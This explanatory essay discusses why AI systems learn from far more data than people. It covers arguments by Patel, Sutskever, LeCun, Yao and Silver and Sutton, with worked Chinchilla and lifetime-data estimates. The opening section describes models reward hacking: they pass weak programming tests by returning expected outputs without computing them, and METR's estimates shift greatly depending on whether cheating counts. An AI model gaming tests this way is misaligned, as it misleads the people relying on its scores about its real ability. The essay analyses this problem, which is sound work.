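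The problem and its automatic grader play the same role as a robot's simulator. They stand in for what people actually want, and the model learns whatever scores well. A mathematics problem has no physical dynamics to simulate incorrectly, so any errors are in the problem or the reward.

Suppose a programming task has tests so weak that a program can pass them by returning the expected outputs without calculating them. If the model solves the task properly in 1 percent of attempts and uses the shortcut in 20 percent, about 95 percent of the rewards go to the shortcut. Training then makes the shortcut more common, and the score rises while the model gets no better at programming. More training makes this worse, just as it can teach a robot to exploit an error in a physics engine.

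In Wang and colleagues' experiment with the wind problem, the effect of replacing the correct answer with a wrong one depended on which wrong answer they used. With 929725, which the model never guessed, MATH500 accuracy still reached 64.4 percent, probably because formatting improved. With 4, which the model sometimes produced by itself, the model learned to give that answer and accuracy reached only 57.0 percent. Rewarding a plausible mistake trains the model to repeat it, while a grader that never gives a reward just wastes the attempts.

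Cheating also makes it hard to measure what a trained model can do. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. For GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, METR estimated 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure and over 270 hours if it counts as success, but it considers neither figure robust. This kind of evaluation also cannot show whether faulty graders in training taught the model to cheat.

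Checking outputs is even harder for tasks such as creative writing, which have no single correct answer. Developers use other language models as judges for these tasks, but Yang and colleagues point out that the judges' scores are only a proxy for what people want. If the same system also generates its own practice problems, the model, the judge and the problems can adapt to one another while real performance stagnates or falls. Yang and colleagues therefore recommend evaluating the accuracy of the feedback and the quality of the practice problems separately from the model's ability.

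## Arguments about whether the limits will hold for highly capable agents

Nobody can yet test agents far more capable than today's, so predictions about whether they would face the same limits rest partly on argument. Some researchers think neural networks learn in a fundamentally worse way than people and will keep needing too much data. Others expect prior knowledge or continual learning to solve the problem. The inefficiency may also last but hardly matter.

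### A different way of learning

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026) that AI models have improved mainly through more and better data, with little clear progress in how efficiently they learn from it. He treats reinforcement learning as a way to produce good examples for the model to learn from. Producing them with GRPO can take hundreds or thousands of attempts at a problem that a student would practise once or twice. The model also has to succeed occasionally at the start, so companies pay experts to write examples and grading rules. Patel estimates that they pay at least hundreds of experts for each skill.

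As further evidence that data matters more than training tricks, Patel notes that open models lag the best closed ones by only about four months. Competitors can copy a model's data by querying it, but they can't copy its training tricks that way. This evidence is indirect, because training methods also spread through publications and staff who change jobs.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, attributes the problem to poor generalisation. In an interview with Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* (2025), he compared two students who both do well at competitive programming, one after 10,000 hours of practice and the other after 100. The second will probably have the better career, and he likened current models to a more extreme version of the first. He also described a model that fixes one bug by introducing another, then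 brings back the first when asked to fix the second. He suggested that reinforcement learning may make models too narrow, and that companies may design their training tasks to resemble the tests.

He expects value functions to make language-model training more efficient, because a model could learn that an approach was unpromising before reaching the final answer. But he thinks training without value functions can achieve the same results more slowly, so a better value function would not fix poor generalisation.

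Yann LeCun, who left Meta in 2025 to found the company AMI, argued in an interview covered by IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026) that training on text alone will never produce human-level intelligence, because text leaves out most of what people learn from the physical world. He still expects language models to help in many more areas where they can write code, according to The News International's *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*.

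### Prior knowledge as the missing ingredient

Shunyu Yao, then a researcher at OpenAI, argues nearly the opposite in *The Second Half* (2025). Reinforcement learning has three parts (the algorithm, the environment and the agent's prior knowledge), and he says researchers spent decades on the algorithm when prior knowledge mattered most. OpenAI first tried to turn the whole digital world into training environments. Its agents learned to play Dota 2 and control a robot hand, but these skills did not transfer to other domains. Language pretraining later supplied the general knowledge these agents had lacked.

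Pretraining alone was not enough to overcome these limits. Yao's early agent CALM used a pretrained language model to play text games, but it still needed millions of steps to improve at one game, and what it learned did not carry over to others. Yao credits reasoning with the improvement in later agents. For example, before opening a chest, a reasoning agent can write that the dungeon is dangerous, that it needs a weapon and that the weapon may be in a locked box.

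In classical theory, letting an agent write out thoughts before acting should make learning harder, because there are endlessly many possible thoughts and none directly changes the world. They are like empty boxes added to a choice between two boxes, one of which contains a million dollars. A random choice between the original two is worth $500,000 on average, but adding endless empty boxes reduces that to zero. Written thoughts help only because pretraining has already made useful ones more likely. The experiments on unfamiliar grid games support Yao's argument, because the language models did far worse with reasoning switched off.

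Yao also writes that a software engineer gets better at fixing a company's code as the code becomes familiar, while current agents solve many problems in the same code without gaining that familiarity. Standard benchmarks do not measure this limit because they treat every task as independent.

### Spreading the cost over many uses

Patel thinks models can be very valuable even if they never learn as efficiently as people. A person who had to read every public repository on GitHub before becoming a competent programmer would not be worth training. A model can do exactly that, and its developer can then run as many copies as customers want. If training costs F, each use costs c and there are n uses, the average cost per use is

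$$\frac{F}{n} + c$$

With a billion uses, a billion dollars of training adds only one dollar to the cost of each. This argument fails for rare tasks, where someone who can learn from three examples keeps an advantage. Suppose it costs $5 million to teach a model one office skill, and each use then saves $10. The training pays for itself after 500,000 uses, which is realistic for a common kind of spreadsheet but not for a task that one firm does 200 times a year.

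The share of the economy this covers therefore depends on how often jobs involve problems unlike those in the training data. Patel thinks software engineering is one of the jobs where such problems come up daily, and would bet that demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than in 2026.

In an earlier essay, *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), he was more sceptical of training models in advance for each skill. He argued that either models will soon learn on the job, which would make that training pointless, or they won't, and then artificial general intelligence is not imminent. These are not the only possibilities, because a model that learned slowly on the job would still benefit from training beforehand. A company could also profit from such a model long before it matched a new employee.

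### Learning from continual experience

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Silver and Sutton, two leading reinforcement-learning researchers, argue that agents will overcome the limits of human data by learning mainly from their own experience. They say that imitation cannot take an agent beyond what people already know and that developers are running out of good human data, whereas the data an agent generates improves as the agent does.

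They propose four changes:

- An agent would learn over months or years instead of starting afresh with each conversation.
- It would act directly in digital and physical environments.
- Its rewards would come from measured consequences, such as exam results or the strength of a material, and not from an expert's opinion of its plan.
- It would plan with a model of the world and could develop ways of reasoning unlike human ones.

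A second network would combine the measurements into a reward that suits the user's goal and change the combination if the user was dissatisfied.

Their main example is AlphaProof, which started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, generated 100 million more through reinforcement learning and reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. This is good evidence that an agent can use experience to surpass its human examples, but weak evidence about sample efficiency. AlphaProof needed a thousand times as many proofs as it started with, and could produce them only because a computer checked each one quickly and exactly.

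Vedder gives another reason to learn by acting. A model that only imitates text sees what people wrote but never tests cause and effect. Such models also guess confidently, because a confident guess usually looks more like the right answer than "I don't know" does. Reinforcement learning penalises a wrong guess if the model doesn't correct it.

Silver has since left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence with about a billion dollars of reported funding, according to *Era of Experience* (2026). LeCun's AMI has raised a similar amount, so both men now have a commercial interest in their arguments.

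### How much data a larger model could save

One reply to Patel is that models are simply too small. Larger models learn more from the same data, and the brain has about 100 trillion synapses, while Patel puts frontier models at roughly five trillion parameters. He answers with a formula from the Chinchilla paper, a 2022 DeepMind study of how best to train language models. For a model with N parameters and D training tokens, the loss (the average error in predicting the next token) is approximately

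$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

E is the error that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited data. The other two terms shrink as the model and its data grow. The computation needed for training is roughly proportional to N times D. When a developer has divided a fixed amount of computation in the best way, making the model 1 percent larger and the data 1 percent smaller no longer reduces the loss, which means that

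$$\frac{\alpha A}{N^{\alpha}} = \frac{\beta B}{D^{\beta}}$$

The model's term is then β/α times as large as the data term, so together they come to (1 + β/α)B/D^β. In an infinitely large model, the first of these terms disappears. It can therefore reach the same loss with a smaller amount of data, D′, for which

$$\frac{B}{D'^{\beta}} = \Big(1+\frac{\beta}{\alpha}\Big)\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{D}{D'} = \Big(1+\frac{\beta}{\alpha}\Big)^{1/\beta}$$

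With the original exponents, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, the ratio is 1.82 to the power 3.57, or about 8.5, so Patel's "factor of ~10" is right. He estimates that people are thousands to millions of times more efficient, and 8.5 accounts for less than one of the three to six factors of ten in that gap. Using 20 times as many parameters, enough to match the number of synapses in the brain, would reduce the data needed by a factor of only about 4.5.

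The conclusion does not depend much on the exact constants. If both exponents were 0.35, the limit would be about 7, and equal exponents would have to be as low as 0.1 for it to reach 1,000. The amount of data the original model was trained on, relative to its size, matters more. Developers often train a small model on extra data because it is cheaper to run. If that model had ten times the best amount of data for its size, an infinitely large model could match it with about 29 times less data.

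Researchers fitted the formula to ordinary language models that saw most of their data once, so applying it to an infinitely large model extrapolates far beyond that range. The formula also assumes a fixed learning method, but repeating the same text up to about four times can work nearly as well as collecting four times as much, and a new method could change the curve altogether. Patel's calculation is a good argument that making current models larger will not close the gap, but it does not address whether other methods could.

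### Counting a lifetime of data

The size of the gap depends heavily on what counts as data. Patel assumes that a person hears and reads 2,000 words an hour. Over 18 years with 16 waking hours a day, that comes to 210 million words, which is consistent with his figure of about 200 million tokens. He puts frontier models at tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens and calls the difference close to a millionfold. A millionfold difference requires 200 trillion tokens, which is in the upper part of his range. LeCun's figure of 20 trillion for a typical model makes the ratio 100,000.

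| What counts as the person's data | Person | Language model | Ratio of model to person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language until adulthood (Patel) | 200 million tokens | 20 trillion tokens | 100,000 |
| All the senses until adulthood (Patel), taking 20 to 200 billion tokens | 20 to 200 billion tokens | 20 trillion tokens | 100 to 1,000 |
| Vision until age four (LeCun) | about 100 terabytes | about 100 terabytes | about 1 |

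LeCun estimates that a child takes in 115 terabytes of visual data by the age of four, based on two megabytes a second through the optic nerves over 16,000 waking hours. For text, he assumes 20 to 30 trillion tokens of three bytes each, or 60 to 90 terabytes. At three bytes per token, the child's visual data would come to about 38 trillion tokens, far more than Patel counts for all the senses by adulthood. LeCun's and Patel's estimates differ so much mainly because vision is repetitive. Most of what reaches the eye at one moment was already there a moment earlier, and there is no agreed way to subtract the repetition.

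Patel responds to such counts by arguing that the extra sensory data cannot be what makes people intelligent, because blind and deaf people are as intelligent as anyone else. This is a strong objection to LeCun's emphasis on vision, but a weaker one to the general idea that physical experience matters, since a blind child still moves, touches and hears. Equal byte counts alone are also not enough to conclude that text is inadequate, because one could equally take them to mean that people need as much data as models do. LeCun's conclusion depends on his claim that text lacks the right information.

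Comparing how people and machines learn to drive raises the same difficulty. Patel writes that a teenager learns in about 20 hours, and that Waymo and Tesla have needed 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data, even counting the teenager's 16 years of earlier experience. Those 16 years contain about 93,000 waking hours. Tesla's customers have driven some 10 billion miles with its supervised software, which at 30 miles an hour would take about 3,600 times as long as those waking hours. Waymo's roughly 200 million driverless miles would take only about 70 times as long, although Waymo also trains on simulated driving. Neither figure measures how much data the companies needed, and a network small enough to run in a car probably needs more data than a large one would.

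Part of the gap in sample efficiency between humans and learning programs still seems real. No developer has yet given a general-purpose learning program the equivalent of 18 years of varied experience and then taught it to drive in a few dozen hours.

### What evolution could have stored

Another objection to Patel's comparison is that people begin with the results of billions of years of evolution. He replies that the genome is too small to hold a pretrained network. He puts the genome at three gigabytes, of which only 1 to 2 percent codes for proteins, whereas a frontier model takes up terabytes.

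The genome is smaller than that. It has about three billion base pairs, and each has four possible values and so carries two bits, for a total of 0.75 gigabytes. Five trillion parameters at two bytes each take up ten terabytes, about 13,000 times as much. The share of the genome that codes for proteins matters less, because other DNA controls when and where genes are active. But even the whole genome is too small to store the strengths of the brain's connections.

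However, a small amount of information can save an agent much experience. In the hidden-sequence task from learning theory, 20 bits specify the correct sequence, and an agent that started with them would avoid about half a million failed episodes on average. So although the genome's size limits how much information evolution could store, it does not limit how much learning that information could save. Patel himself thinks evolution probably found good settings and objectives for learning, which take little space to store.

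Sutskever suggests that emotions act partly as a value function built in by evolution. He described a man who lost his emotions after brain damage. The man could still speak well and solve puzzles, but he took hours to choose his socks and made very bad financial decisions. One case is weak evidence, but it shows how something simple enough to inherit could guide a lifetime of learning.

Evolution cannot have prepared people specifically for programming or advanced mathematics. According to CTech, Sutskever says that people still learn these subjects from less data and more robustly than AI systems do, and he concludes that people have "better machine learning, period." If so, their advantage is in their general method of learning, and engineers might be able to discover an equivalent.

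### From pretraining loss to new tasks

The Chinchilla formula is almost no help in predicting how many attempts a trained model needs to learn a new game. The model's parameter count (N) and number of training tokens (D) are fixed once training ends, but its play improves as the record of attempts in its input grows, and the formula has no term for the length of that record. Models with lower loss have generally been better at learning from their input, but loss alone does not determine how well a model does this.

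This explains why Patel's huge ratio doesn't contradict the results on unfamiliar games, where the best language models needed about as many steps as people. His point about learning after pretraining is harder to answer. He writes that an educated person does not need 100 professors to learn another programming language, but a pretrained model does. This is too strong for a small language with a short manual, since a model can often use unfamiliar software after reading its documentation. For deeper skills, however, developers still train the weights on large numbers of tasks. The disagreement is therefore about how much a model can learn from its input alone, and how long that learning lasts.

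### Whether learning in context lasts

A model loses what it learns in context when the record leaves its input. LeCun counts this lack of persistent memory among the main defects of language models. Silver and Sutton also want learning to last, but their definition of reinforcement learning allows an agent to adapt through its input as well as its weights.

A longer input helps only up to a point. At Patel's rates of 2,000 words an hour and one token per word, a million tokens would hold 500 hours of language, or about 12 working weeks. An agent that also records screens and program output would fill that input much sooner. It would then have to summarise its experience, and agents in the games with misleading rules learned less when they did so. Updating the weights instead can make an agent lose old skills, as the football goalkeeper did when its developers trained it on new situations.

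Researchers could settle much of this by giving agents several hundred problems from one unfamiliar codebase, in order, and measuring how much time and human help each problem takes. They would compare an agent that starts afresh on every problem, one that only keeps notes, and one that keeps notes and also has its weights updated. If the agent with only notes kept improving at the rate of a new employee long after the full record of its work had become too long for its input, weight updates would be less important than Patel and LeCun think. If it levelled off while the agent with updated weights kept improving, they would be right about the limit, and continual training would be the remedy.

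### Slow and expensive feedback

Silver and Sutton accept that physical experience takes time. A new drug needs real trials even if an AI system designed it, and they think such delays may act as "a natural brake" on AI systems that improve themselves. The delays also slow human researchers. Poor sample efficiency makes them much longer, because the learner has to wait for each additional outcome.

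Suppose an experiment takes six months and a laboratory can run ten at once. An agent that needs 20 outcomes finishes in a year, while one that needs 1,000 takes 50 years. More laboratories would shorten this, as long as later experiments do not depend on earlier results. A service with many users can also pool their feedback. With a million users, a health assistant that gets one useful measurement per user each month collects 12 million a year instead of 12. Pooling teaches it what works for people in general but helps it much less to adapt to one unusual person.

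Robotics is the best current test, because practice is slow and there is no equivalent of the internet to learn from. Patel notes that a person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot by remote control within hours, whereas millions of hours of demonstrations have not produced robots that can do complex, open-ended work. But prior knowledge does help, and Vedder reports that GPT-6 Astra can control robots on basic tasks without further training, which he credits to its pretraining on first-person human video and recordings of people operating robots. Physical Intelligence's pretrained robots improved after a short period of practice, which also favours Yao's view, but they could already do a version of the task.

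Researchers could settle this question by counting how many real outcomes a pretrained agent needs to improve as much as an expert does, on a task with no good simulator and no close match in the training data. If the agent needed the same few dozen outcomes as the expert, slow feedback would limit both about equally. If it needed thousands, poor sample efficiency would still limit it wherever outcomes are slow or expensive to obtain, however cheap computation became.

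### Whether capability brings robustness

More capable models cope better with some changes, as Claude Opus 5 did when a game's characters or layout changed. However, the attacks on superhuman Go programs show that a highly capable system can still be vulnerable to an opponent who looks for its weaknesses. Sutskever's example of the two alternating bugs is less systematic evidence, but it suggests that a model can pass difficult tests and still fail in ways that a competent person would not.

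Silver and Sutton expect robustness to come from continued learning. An agent that keeps adapting could notice that hardware had failed and work around it, while a fixed system might carry on as before. This would help when the agent has time to recover, but it would not prevent a serious first mistake. Continued learning could also make the agent worse, so a safety test would apply only to the version tested.

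To find out whether capability itself improves robustness, researchers would have to test several generations of models, measuring both the failure rate under random changes and the effort an attacker needs to cause a failure. If capability brings general robustness, the failure rate should fall and the effort should rise. If failures under random changes became rare but attacks still took little effort, the newer models would be more dependable in ordinary use but not against a determined opponent.

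### Whether automated research will find better algorithms

According to Patel, AI companies plan to automate AI research first and have the automated researchers solve the sample efficiency problem. This plan depends on whether systems that learn inefficiently can discover how to learn efficiently. Patel leaves this question open, and criticises both those who dismiss any acceleration and those who assume that superintelligence will follow immediately.

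AI agents might overcome these limits by doing AI research themselves. Small training experiments are quick to run and easy to score, so AI research suits current methods better than drug development does. The machine-discovered update rule also outperformed human-designed rules on benchmarks that were not used to develop it. And every model can use a discovery once it has been made, so even very inefficient research could be worthwhile.

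Automated researchers might not overcome these limits. According to IT之家, Tom Zahavy argues in a DeepMind paper that language models cannot replace human genius because they do not make creative leaps. Sutskever does not think another hundredfold increase in scale would transform what models can do, and says the field has returned to an "age of research". If progress needs a new idea, trying many small variations might not be enough. Automated researchers would also face the benchmark problem Vinitsky describes, and could adopt many changes that help only on the tests they use.

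Success would be fairly easy to recognise. A method found mainly by AI systems would have to match a standard model's abilities using, say, a hundredth of the data, which is well beyond the 8.5-fold saving that larger models of the current kind could provide. Independent groups would also have to reproduce the saving in larger models and in a different field such as robotics. Failure is harder to establish, because a large discovery could still follow years of small gains.
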